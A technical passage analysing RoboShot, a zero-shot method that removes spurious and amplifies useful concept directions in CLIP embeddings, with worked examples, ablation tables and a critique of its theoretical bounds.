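A direction can be poor even when the concept is right. Adila and colleagues showed this on Waterbirds using only "land" and "water", which they already knew to be the relevant spurious concepts. They compared the single words with averages of related terms, as in their earlier test of averaging. To isolate the effect, they used the bare class names "landbird" and "waterbird" and left out amplification.

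| Embeddings used for removal | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited CLIP) | 86.6 | 29.6 | 57.0 |
| Single words | 87.1 | 31.5 | 55.6 |
| Averages of related terms | 78.8 | 55.1 | 23.7 |

The single words raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.9 points, while the averages raised it by 25.5. Naming the right concept therefore helped little without a better vector for it. Removal with ChatGPT's own answers and slightly different class texts had reached 50.4%, so the averages for two known concepts worked about as well as a language model's list of concepts.

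The effect is surprisingly large, given that averaging brought text embeddings only slightly closer to matching images in the tests with colours and a square. Those tests measured closeness to images of one concept, whereas a direction for removal has to separate images of land from images of water. A small change in each text embedding can matter much more for the difference between them.

The 8.3-point drop in average accuracy has two possible explanations. Averaging may have isolated the background better, as Adila and colleagues believe. Even a perfect removal would then lower accuracy on typical images, where the background had helped the model classify the bird correctly. Alternatively, the related terms may have made the direction broader, so that removing it also removed information about the birds. For example, a list of terms related to water could easily include some that fit ducks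 better than landbirds. Separate accuracies for the four groups would help distinguish these explanations.

### The gap between text and image embeddings

RoboShot derives its directions from text and applies them to images, which assumes that a concept has the same direction in both. But CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space. Liang and colleagues named this separation the modality gap and measured a distance of 0.82 between the centre of 5,000 image embeddings and the centre of their captions' embeddings. All the embeddings had length one, so two at right angles would be 1.41 apart.

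The gap exists before training. Liang and colleagues found that an encoder with random weights maps its inputs into a narrow cone, and that different random weights give different cones. The embeddings from CLIP's two encoders therefore start apart, and the training objective keeps them apart. However, *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) cites experiments by Shi and colleagues which indicate that neither the starting weights nor differences in the data cause the gap.

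#### A constant gap cancels

For RoboShot, the shape of the gap matters more than its cause. *Hide and Seek* (2026) models each embedding, before CLIP scales it to length one, as the centre of its modality plus an offset for the concept that texts and images share:

$$V_{\text{dog, text}} = \mu_{\text{text}} + V_{\text{dog}}, \qquad V_{\text{dog, image}} = \mu_{\text{image}} + V_{\text{dog}} .$$

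*Hide and Seek* isolates the concept by subtracting an estimate of $\mu_{\text{text}}$, which it computes by averaging the embeddings of many generic words. RoboShot removes $\mu_{\text{text}}$ without estimating it, because it subtracts one phrase's embedding from another's and the shared $\mu_{\text{text}}$ cancels. In this model, the difference between the embeddings of "water background" and "land background" equals the difference between the embeddings of the matching images.

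Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical case for the model in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* They analyse training that starts with image and text embeddings in two tight clusters far apart, and prove that training first flattens each cluster along the line between them. Once neither cluster varies along that line, and if each image's matching probabilities balance those of the texts, training leaves the gap unchanged and aligns the pairs in every other direction. At the end of training, every image-text pair has the same gap vector, which is at right angles to all the variation within each modality. A direction made by subtracting one text embedding from another would then carry over exactly to images.

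Real models only approximate this. Scaling to length one changes different embeddings by different factors, so some of $\mu_{\text{text}}$ can remain after the subtraction. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that, in CLIP and related models, a baseline that shifted the means closed the distance between the centres but left the two distributions almost as far apart as before. The distributions must therefore differ in more than position, and subtracting a constant cannot correct that.

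#### Does the size of the gap matter?

Liang and colleagues reported that changing the width of the modality gap, sometimes by widening it, could improve CLIP's zero-shot accuracy and fairness. Later work suggests the link is weak. Chowers and colleagues found no consistent relation between the gap and accuracy. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a smaller gap didn't always improve performance. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap mostly shrank as the encoders grew, but zero-shot accuracy followed a different pattern.

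A constant gap would have little effect on accuracy, for the same reason that it cancels in a difference. The choice between two classes depends on $x^\top(c^1 - c^0)$, and moving every image by a vector at right angles to $c^1 - c^0$ leaves this value unchanged. Chowers and colleagues found that a smaller gap does make predictions more stable when embeddings change slightly, such as when a text is rephrased. They note that a new caption template alone can reduce a model's accuracy by more than 6%. Directions made from texts also depend on wording, though Chowers and colleagues tested classification and retrieval rather than such directions.

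These accuracies don't measure how well a text-derived direction matches the concept in images. One could check this directly by subtracting the average image embedding of land scenes from that of water scenes, then computing the angle between the result and the text difference. DIAL, by Yalavarthi and colleagues, avoids much of the problem by taking candidate directions from a network that breaks image embeddings into learned features, and using the text embedding only to help choose among them.

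A mismatch could reduce accuracy. Lu and colleagues model a text-derived spurious direction that also contains some of the feature defining the class. In their model, RoboShot has higher worst-group accuracy than TIE only when this contamination is close to zero, and its accuracy falls quickly as contamination grows. The comparison favours TIE, their own method, and rests on a simplified model, but the risk that a contaminated direction reduces accuracy doesn't depend on either.

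### When spurious and useful directions coincide

Contamination can make the spurious and useful directions nearly the same. Adila and colleagues think this happened with ALIGN on Waterbirds, where RoboShot lowered worst-group accuracy. When they plotted the directions in ALIGN's text embedding space, they couldn't tell the spurious ones from the useful ones. ALIGN's edited image embeddings stayed within the region of the originals but were less spread out, whereas CLIP's moved well away from its originals.

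QR doesn't prevent this, because RoboShot computes the two bases separately. Each basis has right angles within itself, but a spurious direction can still lie close to a useful one. Amplification then can't repair what removal has done. Suppose the angle between a spurious direction and a useful one is $\theta$, and an embedding contains the useful concept with weight $a$. Removing the spurious direction reduces the component along the useful one to $a \sin^2\theta$, and amplification doubles it to

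$$2a \sin^2\theta .$$

If the two directions are less than 45° apart, the useful concept ends up weaker than it started, before any rescaling. At 30° it has half its original strength, and at 0° it disappears.

The plot is limited evidence of overlap, since vectors that look alike in a plot can differ in dimensions it leaves out, and the paper doesn't report the angles. But another result also suggests overlap. ALIGN's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds improved with amplification alone and fell whenever RoboShot removed the spurious directions, as one would expect if those directions also contained information about the birds. Computing the angles between the two sets of directions requires only the text encoder, so a user could check for overlap before editing any images.

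## Removing and amplifying concept directions

RoboShot first removes the part of each image embedding that lies along the spurious directions, then amplifies the part that lies along the useful ones by doubling it. It classifies the edited embedding with the usual zero-shot rule.

### The algorithm line by line

The inputs are an image embedding $x$, the class embeddings $c^0$ and $c^1$, the spurious directions $v^1, \dots, v^S$ and the useful directions $u^1, \dots, u^R$. Adila and colleagues write the procedure for two classes:

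1. For each spurious direction $v^j$ in turn, subtract the component of $x$ along it: $\; x \leftarrow x - \dfrac{\langle x, v^j \rangle}{\langle v^j, v^j \rangle}\, v^j$.
2. Rescale the result to length one before going on to the next spurious direction: $\; x \leftarrow x / \lVert x \rVert$.
3. After the last removal, take each useful direction $u^k$ in turn and add the component of $x$ along it once more: $\; x \leftarrow x + \dfrac{\langle x, u^k \rangle}{\langle u^k, u^k \rangle}\, u^k$.
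4. Predict class 1 if $x^\top c^0 < x^\top c^1$, and class 0 otherwise.

QR decomposition produces directions of length one at right angles to each other. The denominators therefore equal one and matter only for directions of other lengths, and the removals can be done in any order. Removal comes before amplification, and this order affects the result if a spurious direction overlaps with a useful one.

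Rescaling happens only during removal, and it doesn't change predictions. Every other operation is linear, so dividing $x$ by its length at any stage divides all the final class scores by the same positive number. The only exception is an embedding that lies entirely within the spurious directions, because removal then leaves a zero vector, which can't be rescaled. Rescaling changes the size of the scores, so scores from different stages of the edit aren't directly comparable.

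In an earlier version of the paper, Adila and colleagues mention a more general form of amplification with an adjustable strength $\nu$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \nu \, \frac{\langle x, u^k \rangle}{\langle u^k, u^k \rangle}\, u^k .$$

RoboShot's amplification corresponds to $\nu = 1$, which doubles the component along the concept direction, and setting $\nu = -1$ turns the same formula into removal. RoboShot omits $\nu$ as a parameter because tuning it would require labelled examples. Doubling is therefore a default, and a different strength might work better on a particular dataset.

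### A landbird over water

Adila and colleagues illustrate the edit with an invented image of a landbird over water. The example has only two axes. One runs from land to water and the other from waterbird to landbird, so $z_{\text{land}} = -z_{\text{water}}$ and $z_{\text{waterbird}} = -z_{\text{landbird}}$. The background is stronger than the bird in the image embedding, and both class embeddings contain some background too:

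$$x = 0.7\, z_{\text{water}} + 0.3\, z_{\text{landbird}},$$

$$c^{\text{waterbird}} = 0.4\, z_{\text{water}} + 0.6\, z_{\text{waterbird}}, \qquad c^{\text{landbird}} = 0.4\, z_{\text{land}} + 0.6\, z_{\text{landbird}} .$$

The score for "waterbird" is $0.7 \times 0.4 - 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.1$. The score for "landbird" is $-0.1$, so the classifier gets the bird wrong.

Suppose that the language model's answers give the spurious direction $v = 0.9\, z_{\text{water}} + 0.1\, z_{\text{landbird}}$. It is mostly water but contains a little of the bird, an impurity that the paper's theory treats as random noise. The inner product of $x$ and $v$ is $0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66$, and that of $v$ with itself is $0.82$. Removal therefore subtracts $0.66 / 0.82 \approx 0.805$ times $v$, which leaves

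$$\hat{x} = -0.0244\, z_{\text{water}} + 0.2195\, z_{\text{landbird}} .$$

"Landbird" now scores higher, 0.1415 to −0.1415. Removing the impure direction took out about a quarter of the bird component along with the water, and it slightly overcorrected the background, leaving a small land component. Removing a pure water direction would have left the bird component intact and given a landbird score of 0.18.

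For amplification, the useful direction is $u = 0.1\, z_{\text{water}} + 0.9\, z_{\text{landbird}}$. Its inner product with $\hat{x}$ is 0.1951, so the step adds $0.1951 / 0.82 \approx 0.238$ times $u$. The embedding becomes

$$-0.0006\, z_{\text{water}} + 0.4337\, z_{\text{landbird}},$$

and the scores are about 0.26 for "landbird" and −0.26 for "waterbird".

Amplification can't change any decision in this example, although Adila and colleagues count the larger margin as a further benefit. The example has only two axes, so removing one direction puts every image on a single line, and amplification multiplies all their scores by the same factor, 1.84. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so other concepts remain after removal, and amplification can increase the weight of useful concepts relative to the others.

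The same arithmetic applies to a landbird over land, which we write as $0.7\, z_{\text{land}} + 0.3\, z_{\text{landbird}}$. The table gives the score for "landbird", and the score for "waterbird" is always its negative.

| Image | Unedited | After removal | After both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird over water | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Landbird over land | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Removing the background direction helps the classifier on the image with the misleading background, but it also removes evidence for the correct label on the other image. Both images are classified correctly after the removal, but the classifier could misclassify a landbird over land that it had recognised mainly by its background.

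Adila and colleagues found the same pattern in real images from Waterbirds and CelebA. They measured each image's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its score for the wrong one. Removing the concept direction raised the margins of images whose spurious attribute pointed to the wrong class, such as waterbirds on land, and lowered the margins of the others. Average accuracy rises if more images go from a negative margin to a positive one than the reverse, and falls if fewer do.

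### Editing the class embeddings instead

The edit can be written as a pair of matrices. Let the columns of $V$ be the spurious directions and the columns of $U$ the useful ones, with each set orthonormal, and let

$$P = I - VV^\top, \qquad H = I + UU^\top .$$

$P$ performs all the removals and $H$ all the amplifications. Leaving aside the rescaling, which doesn't affect predictions, RoboShot turns $x$ into $HPx$. Both matrices are symmetric, so

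$$(HPx)^\top (c^1 - c^0) = x^\top PH\,(c^1 - c^0) .$$

The left side is the decision for an edited image with the original class embeddings. The right side is the decision for the original image with edited class embeddings, where amplification now comes before removal. The two sides are equal for every image. With more than two classes, replacing each $c^j$ by $PHc^j$ has the same effect.

A user can therefore edit a few class embeddings once without changing the image embeddings, which remain intact for other tasks where the background is useful, such as sorting photographs by landscape.

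Rescaling the edited class embeddings to length one breaks the equivalence. Rescaling an image embedding multiplies all its class scores by the same number, which preserves their order, but the class embeddings have different lengths after the edit, so rescaling them can change the order. Suppose two edited class embeddings have lengths 0.6 and 0.9 and give an image scores of 0.12 and 0.15. After rescaling, the scores are 0.20 and 0.17, so the prediction changes from the second class to the first.

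#### What the classifier ignores after the edit

Removal is the last operation on the class embeddings, so $PH(c^1 - c^0)$ has no component along any of the spurious directions. The decision therefore doesn't depend on the original image's components along those directions. Amplification may put a small component along $v$ back into an edited image, as it does in the bird example, but the size of that component depends only on what was left after removal.

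Removal is complete only for the directions in $V$, which may differ from the true concept. In the example, the landbird embedding minus the waterbird embedding starts with a weight of −0.8 on water and 1.2 on landbird. Removal changes these weights to −0.14 and 1.27. Before the edit, the classifier mistook a landbird over water for a waterbird whenever the water component was more than 1.5 times the bird component. After the edit, it makes this mistake only when the water component is more than nine times the bird component.

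The equation also offers a partial check on the language model's answers. Before any edit, a spurious direction $v$ contributes

$$(x^\top v)\,\big(v^\top (c^1 - c^0)\big)$$

to the decision between two classes. If the second factor is close to zero, the classifier barely uses that direction, and removing it on its own will change few decisions. Computing this factor requires only the text encoder. It can't show whether a concept is spurious, because a useful direction should have a large factor too. But it would identify answers that have no bearing on a given classifier. Adila and colleagues don't report it for their directions.

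#### Chuang and colleagues: removal from the class embeddings

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, took a similar measurement. They computed the cosine similarity between texts for the classes and texts for the spurious attribute:

| Class text | Similarity to one attribute | Similarity to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land: 0.75 | Water: 0.66 |
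| Waterbird | Land: 0.65 | Water: 0.70 |
| Dark hair | Male: 0.83 | Female: 0.78 |
| Blond hair | Male: 0.77 | Female: 0.85 |

Each class's text embedding is closer to the attribute that usually accompanies the class, so the class embeddings already contain the spurious correlation before the classifier processes any image.

Chuang and colleagues remove the attribute from these class embeddings. They put the embeddings of handwritten texts about the attribute into the columns of a matrix $A$ and multiply each class embedding by

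$$P_0 = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top .$$

The inverse corrects for overlap between the columns, as QR decomposition does in RoboShot. If $V$ is an orthonormal basis for the space that $A$ spans, $P_0$ equals $P$. Adila and colleagues point out that this concurrent work edits the classifier, while RoboShot edits the image embeddings. For removal, this difference doesn't change any classification decision unless the class embeddings are rescaled. The main differences are that RoboShot also amplifies concept directions and gets its concepts from a language model.

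Chuang and colleagues also build their directions from whole texts, such as those for "land" and "water", whereas RoboShot uses the difference between two texts. The space spanned by two texts contains both their difference and their sum, so Chuang and colleagues remove one more direction than RoboShot would for the same pair. The sum largely reflects what all texts have in common, and the similarities in the table suggest that removing it does little. The waterbird text minus the landbird text has an inner product of 0.14 with "water" minus "land", but only −0.06 with "water" plus "land". For hair colour, the corresponding figures are 0.13 and 0.01. Removing the sum takes a large part out of every class embedding, but that part is nearly the same for both classes, so most of the loss cancels when the classes are compared.

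Chuang and colleagues got mixed results from removal alone. With CLIP ViT-L/14, removal raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 45.3% to 61.4% but lowered it on CelebA from 72.8% to 71.1%. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, worst-group accuracy rose from 39.6% to 48.1% on Waterbirds and fell from 75.9% to 61.4% on CelebA. The last result may be a copying error, because its worst-group accuracy, average accuracy and gap are all identical to those for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds. Chuang and colleagues considered the improvement limited and added a correction for imprecise texts.

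RoboShot's removal step raised the worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 by 8.5 points on each dataset. This gain can't be fairly compared with the one Chuang and colleagues reported, because the unedited ViT-L/14 scored 27.3% on Waterbirds in the RoboShot experiments, 18 points lower than in theirs. The wording of the class texts or the version of the model's weights may explain this difference, which is larger than the gain from removal in either paper.

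#### Editing both sides

RoboShot's algorithm changes only the image embedding, although the accompanying text describes the edit as shaping "input and class embeddings". The earlier version by Adila and colleagues mentions a variant that also updates the class embeddings. Applying the same edit to both would have a stronger effect. If the spurious and useful directions are at right angles, removing the spurious component from the class embedding too doesn't change the score, because that component is already gone from the image embedding. But the useful component doubles in both embeddings, so it counts four times as much as in the original score.

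### How amplification can increase errors

Amplification adds no new evidence about an image. Let $c^+$ be the embedding of the correct class and $c^-$ that of the wrong one. Before the edit, the useful directions together contribute

$$m_U = \sum_k (x^\top u^k)\,\big((u^k)^\top (c^+ - c^-)\big)$$

to the margin, and amplification alone adds exactly $m_U$ again. If an image leans towards the wrong class along a useful direction, the corresponding term is negative and amplification doubles the damage.

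A hummingbird, for example, is a landbird with a long beak. Suppose the beak contributes −0.03 to its margin and everything else contributes 0.05. The margin is then 0.02, so the classifier is right. Doubling the beak's contribution to −0.06 lowers the margin to −0.01, which makes the classifier wrong.

The language model's answers about the classes don't prevent this. They may correctly associate waterbirds with longer beaks, but RoboShot uses them only to find a direction that separates long beaks from short ones. CLIP's class embeddings determine which end of that direction counts in favour of which class. If the embedding for "waterbird" is closer to the short-beak end, amplification strengthens that mistake.

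Amplification can also shift all images towards the same class, because a component's sign is measured relative to zero rather than the average image. If every bird photograph matches "long beak" slightly better than "short beak", perhaps because of the wording, then the component has the same sign for every image. Doubling it moves them all towards the same class, including the images of short-beaked birds.

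Removal can correct larger errors than amplification. Suppose that the background contributes −0.30 to an image's margin and the bird contributes 0.10, and that the two directions are at right angles. Removal leaves a margin of 0.10, however strong the background is. Amplification alone doubles the bird's contribution, which raises the margin from −0.20 to −0.10, so the image is still misclassified. Amplification can correct the classification only if the misleading evidence is less than twice as strong as the useful evidence.

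### Testing removal and amplification separately

Adila and colleagues ran RoboShot with removal only, with amplification only and with both. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) on the two datasets with a known spurious attribute.

| Dataset | Model | Unedited | Removal | Amplification | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9 | 50.4 | 30.2 | 54.4 |
| Waterbirds | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3 | 35.8 | 29.8 | 45.2 |
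| Waterbirds | ALIGN | 50.3 | 41.6 | 56.4 | 41.0 |
| Waterbirds | AltCLIP | 35.8 | 59.0 | 35.2 | 54.8 |
| CelebA | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 72.7 | 81.5 | 71.3 | 80.5 |
| CelebA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 74.3 | 82.8 | 73.1 | 82.6 |
| CelebA | ALIGN | 77.2 | 78.0 | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| CelebA | AltCLIP | 79.7 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 77.2 |

For both CLIP models, removal produced most of the gain on these datasets. On CelebA, amplification slightly lowered their worst-group accuracy, whether RoboShot applied it alone or after removal. On Waterbirds, it added little alone but raised ViT-L/14 by 9.4 points after removal. The background may have been too strong for amplification to overcome before removal.

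Amplification helped more than removal on PACS, where the groups are styles, and on VLCS, where they are source datasets. Averaged over the four models, amplification alone raised worst-group accuracy on these two datasets by about 3.3 points, and removal alone raised it by only 0.6. On Waterbirds and CelebA, removal helped more, with a gain of 7.4 points compared with 1.4 for amplification. So where the language model was unlikely to name the attribute that defines the groups, RoboShot gained mostly by strengthening evidence about the objects. On the chest X-rays of CXR14, removal raised worst-group accuracy from 28.9% to 41.8%, amplification lowered it to 21.8%, and the combination reached 41.6%.

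Adila and colleagues tested 17 combinations of model and dataset. Worst-group accuracy was highest with both steps in nine of them, with removal alone in five, with amplification alone in two, and with no edit in one, AltCLIP on CelebA. That result contradicts the claim in the paper's appendix that when the two steps together fail to beat the unedited model, one step alone still does. The claim holds for the other two cases where both steps together fail, ALIGN on Waterbirds and ALIGN on PACS. Even then, choosing the better step requires labelled test results, which a user without labels doesn't have.

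#### Larger margins without higher accuracy

Adila and colleagues found that amplification after removal substantially increased margins on CelebA, both for images with a misleading attribute and for the rest. Surprisingly, adding amplification to removal lowered both CLIP models' average accuracy on CelebA by 0.4 points and their worst-group accuracy by up to 1 point.

These changes are small, but they show that larger margins don't necessarily produce more correct answers. RoboShot doesn't rescale embeddings after amplification, so an amplified embedding is longer and tends to have larger scores. If most images are already classified correctly, their margins grow and the average rises, even if no errors are corrected. The bird example has the same problem, since its final margin is larger only because every score grew by the same factor. Dividing each margin by the length of the edited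 embedding would give a fairer measure.

#### ALIGN on Waterbirds

ALIGN on Waterbirds is the clearest case for using amplification alone, which raised worst-group accuracy there from 50.3% to 56.4%, while removal lowered it to 41.6%. The suspected overlap between ALIGN's spurious and useful directions would explain the drop.

However, amplification also lowered ALIGN's average accuracy from 72.0% to 62.8%. With two classes, amplifying the useful directions can turn a correct answer into an error only if those directions already favoured the wrong class for that image. The net loss of 9.2 points therefore means that the supposedly useful directions favoured the wrong class for at least 9.2% of the test images, including many that ALIGN had originally classified correctly.

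A shift of all images towards one class could explain both changes. It would raise accuracy in that class's groups, including the one that had been worst, and lower accuracy in the other class's groups. The worst group's gain would then come from a different balance between "waterbird" and "landbird" predictions rather than from better recognition of the birds. Separate accuracies for the four groups would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only the average and the worst.

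## A mathematical model of when the edit helps

Directions derived from a language model's answers are only approximate, so removing one also removes some useful information and leaves some of the spurious concept behind. Adila and colleagues model these errors as random noise and bound the average weight of each concept after the edit.

### The noise model

The analysis keeps the earlier picture of an embedding as a weighted sum of $k$ orthonormal concept vectors $z_1, \dots, z_k$. Of these concepts, $S$ are spurious, $R$ are useful and $B$ are neutral, so $k = S + R + B$. Each spurious or useful concept $t$ has one direction aimed at it:

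$$v^t = \gamma_{t,t}\, z_t + \sum_{i \neq t} \gamma_{i,t}\, z_i, \qquad \gamma_{i,t} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2) .$$

The target weight $\gamma_{t,t}$ is a fixed number. The other weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The paper gives neutral concepts a separate standard deviation, but its bounds use $\sigma$ for every concept, so they hold only if the neutral standard deviation is at most $\sigma$.

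Noise that looks small for one concept adds up over many. Suppose there are 100 concepts, the target weight is 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.1. The noise then has an average squared length of $99 \times 0.01 = 0.99$, almost the same as the target's, so the direction typically points about 45° away from its target.

The theorems describe this edit:

$$\hat{x} = x - \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{x^\top v^s}{\lVert v^s \rVert^2}\, v^s + \sum_{r=S+1}^{S+R} \frac{x^\top v^r}{\lVert v^r \rVert^2}\, v^r .$$

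The model differs from the actual algorithm in three ways: it omits QR decomposition, it never rescales the embedding, and it applies every step to the original $x$ instead of the previous step's result. Omitting QR makes little difference in the model, because two directions with 10% noise on 100 concepts have a typical cosine similarity of 0.09, but the real directions appear to overlap much more.

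### Bounds on the edited weights

Let $\alpha_i$ be the weight of concept $i$ before the edit and $A_i$ its weight afterwards. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all random draws of the noise. For a spurious concept $s$, Theorem 4.1 gives

$$|\mathbb{E}A_s| \le |\alpha_s| \left( \frac{(k-1)\,\sigma^2}{\gamma_{s,s}^2} + \sum_{t \neq s}^{S+R} \frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma_{t,t}^2} \right) .$$

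The first term comes from noise in the direction aimed at $s$. The second comes from the other directions, each of which contains a little of $s$ by chance. Both terms are zero if the directions are perfect.

Corollary C.1.1 covers removal without amplification and has a better first term, which can never exceed 1:

$$|\mathbb{E}A_s| \le |\alpha_s| \left( \frac{(k-1)\,\sigma^2}{\gamma_{s,s}^2 + (k-1)\,\sigma^2} + \sum_{t \neq s}^{S} \frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma_{t,t}^2} \right) .$$

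For a useful concept $r$ with a positive weight, Theorem 4.2 gives a lower bound, under the extra assumption that every spurious weight satisfies $\alpha_s \le 0$:

$$\mathbb{E}A_r \ge \left( 2 - \frac{(k-1)\,\sigma^2}{\gamma_{r,r}^2 + (k-1)\,\sigma^2} \right) \alpha_r .$$

With perfect directions, this is the doubling that amplification should produce.

#### The proof for removal

Write $T_t = \lVert v^t \rVert^2 = \sum_i \gamma_{i,t}^2$. Expanding the removal step and collecting everything that multiplies $z_s$ gives

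$$A_s = \alpha_s - \sum_{t=1}^{S} \frac{\gamma_{s,t}}{T_t} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, \gamma_{i,t} .$$

The terms with $i \neq s$ average to zero. Each contains at least one noise weight that is as likely to be positive as negative, and reversing its sign reverses the term without changing $T_t$. Only the terms with $i = s$ remain:

$$\mathbb{E}A_s = \alpha_s\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[ 1 - \frac{\gamma_{s,s}^2}{T_s} \right] - \alpha_s \sum_{t \neq s}^{S} \mathbb{E}\!\left[ \frac{\gamma_{s,t}^2}{T_t} \right] .$$

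The first bracket equals the squared noise in $v^s$ divided by $T_s$. Theorem 4.1 replaces $T_s$ with the smaller number $\gamma_{s,s}^2$, which makes the fraction larger and gives the bound's first term. The corollary instead uses Jensen's inequality, $\mathbb{E}[1/T_s] \ge 1/\mathbb{E}[T_s]$, so the noise stays in the denominator. Replacing each remaining $T_t$ with $\gamma_{t,t}^2$ gives the second term in both results. Amplification adds $R$ more terms of the same kind to the bound in Theorem 4.1.

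### What the bounds say in numbers

The table uses a target weight of 1 and noise of 0.1. The middle columns give the first term of each bound on the spurious weight, as a share of the original weight.

| Number of concepts | Theorem 4.1, first term | Corollary C.1.1, first term | Theorem 4.2, growth of useful weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
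| 512 | 5.11 | 0.84 | 1.16 |

A realistic number of concepts is hard to determine. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* breaks CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings into 50 concepts. These embeddings have 512 dimensions, so at most 512 concept directions can be orthogonal to each other.

The second terms depend on the number of directions. With 100 concepts and five directions of each kind, Theorem 4.1 adds $9 \times 0.01 = 0.09$ to its first term of 0.99. The resulting bound of 1.08 is above 1, so it doesn't rule out an increase in the spurious weight. The corollary adds 0.04 for the four other removal directions, for a total of 0.54.

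The edit works in the model, and Theorem 4.1 is weak because of its proof. Calculating the averages directly for the same ten directions shows that the edit multiplies the spurious weight by 0.50 and the useful weight by 1.50, and leaves the neutral weights unchanged. The ratio of useful to spurious weight therefore triples.

In the earlier example of a landbird over water, the background contributes −0.56 to the margin and the bird contributes 0.36. Halving the background's contribution and multiplying the bird's by 1.5 raises the average margin from −0.20 to 0.26, which corrects the error. For a landbird over land, the same edit lowers the margin from 0.92 to 0.82.

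The model may also explain why averaging many phrases can improve a direction so much. If ten vectors for the same concept have independent noise, averaging them divides the noise variance by ten, and the corollary's first term falls from 0.50 to 0.09. Related phrases probably share some errors, which averaging wouldn't reduce.

#### A mistake in the bound on useful concepts

Theorem 4.2 assumes $\alpha_s \le 0$ to handle the useful information lost in removal. Every spurious direction contains a little of each useful concept by chance, so removing $v^s$ takes an average of $\alpha_r\, \mathbb{E}[\gamma_{r,s}^2 / T_s]$ away from useful concept $r$. The paper's proof has $\alpha_s$ where $\alpha_r$ should be, so the assumption turns this loss into an apparent gain, which the proof then drops.

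The paper's own Theorem C.2, on removal alone, has the correct term. Using it gives a bound that needs no assumption about the spurious weights:

$$\mathbb{E}A_r \ge \left( 2 - \frac{(k-1)\,\sigma^2}{\gamma_{r,r}^2 + (k-1)\,\sigma^2} - \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma_{s,s}^2} \right) \alpha_r .$$

With 100 concepts and five spurious directions, the guaranteed growth drops from 1.50 to 1.45. The published bound fails with 20 spurious directions and five useful ones, where the useful weight grows by an average factor of about 1.43, below the 1.50 guaranteed by Theorem 4.2. The mistake is small when there are few spurious directions, and useful concepts still gain weight in these examples.

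Dropping the sign assumption is not a serious loss, because it couldn't hold across images with both backgrounds. If water has a positive weight in one image, land has a negative weight in another.

### A test on artificial data

Adila and colleagues tested the predictions on artificial data with one spurious, one useful and one neutral concept. They drew 2,500 examples for each of four groups. The useful and spurious weights averaged 1 or −1, depending on the group, and the neutral weight averaged 0.5. They then added increasing noise to the directions and repeated the experiment 100 times. RoboShot restored worst-group accuracy and raised average accuracy until the noise reached about 10 to 20% of the target weight.

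This supports the prediction that less noise gives better results, but the task is easy. In the two groups with a misleading attribute, the useful and spurious evidence cancel exactly on average, so the unedited classifier is right half the time. Even a modest reduction in the spurious weight would raise its accuracy. The neutral concept has the same weight in both class embeddings, so it does not affect the original decision. With perfect directions, removal alone would therefore produce the same predictions as removal and amplification together.

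The 10 to 20% figure also depends on having only three concepts. At 20% noise, almost all the noise in the spurious direction lies along the single useful concept, with a variance of 0.04. If the noise were spread over 100 concepts, 2% per concept would give the same total. With 20% noise on each of those 100 concepts, the corollary's first term would be 0.80, so removal might leave most of the spurious weight in place. The paper's other artificial test had 36 concepts, but it varied the number of directions instead of the noise.

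### From average weights to accuracy

None of the theorems bounds accuracy. They average over hypothetical sets of directions, but a user applies one set to every image. Suppose half of all possible sets would leave an image with a margin of 0.3 and the other half with −0.1. The average margin is 0.1, but the model would misclassify the image with half the sets. Similarly, the average spurious weight could be near zero even if individual sets leave large spurious weights, positive for some sets and negative for others.

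Evidence from real models suggests that this variation matters. Removing randomly chosen directions shrinks all class scores by the same factor on average, so no average margin changes sign. Yet *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) found that it generally lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, especially for CLIP ViT-L/14, although SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 benefited slightly. Removing the same number of directions identified as noise had no effect. The experiment probably removed many more directions than RoboShot would, but it shows that an edit can lower accuracy even when no average margin changes sign.

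#### Worst-group error with normally distributed groups

To predict accuracy, a theory has to include how widely the images in each group vary. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) does this for a trained linear classifier, with normally distributed embeddings in each group. If a group of class $y$ (either 1 or −1) has mean embedding $\mu_g$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a linear classifier with weights $\beta$ and a threshold of zero has the error rate

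$$\text{err}(g) = \Phi\!\left( -\frac{y\, \beta^\top \mu_g}{\sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma\, \beta}} \right),$$

where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $a$. In the worst group, the error rises as $\beta$ aligns with the spurious difference between groups and falls as it aligns with the difference that defines the class. The paper derives its formula for the classifier that ordinary training produces, but notes that the same trade-off applies to other values of $\beta$. That makes it relevant to a zero-shot classifier, whose weights are the difference between two class embeddings.

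On RoboShot's artificial data, this formula gives an error of 50% for the groups with a misleading attribute. Perfect removal would give an error of 2.3% in every group, if the stated image noise of 0.5 is a standard deviation. Applying the formula to real images would require the mean and covariance of each group, which normally requires group labels.

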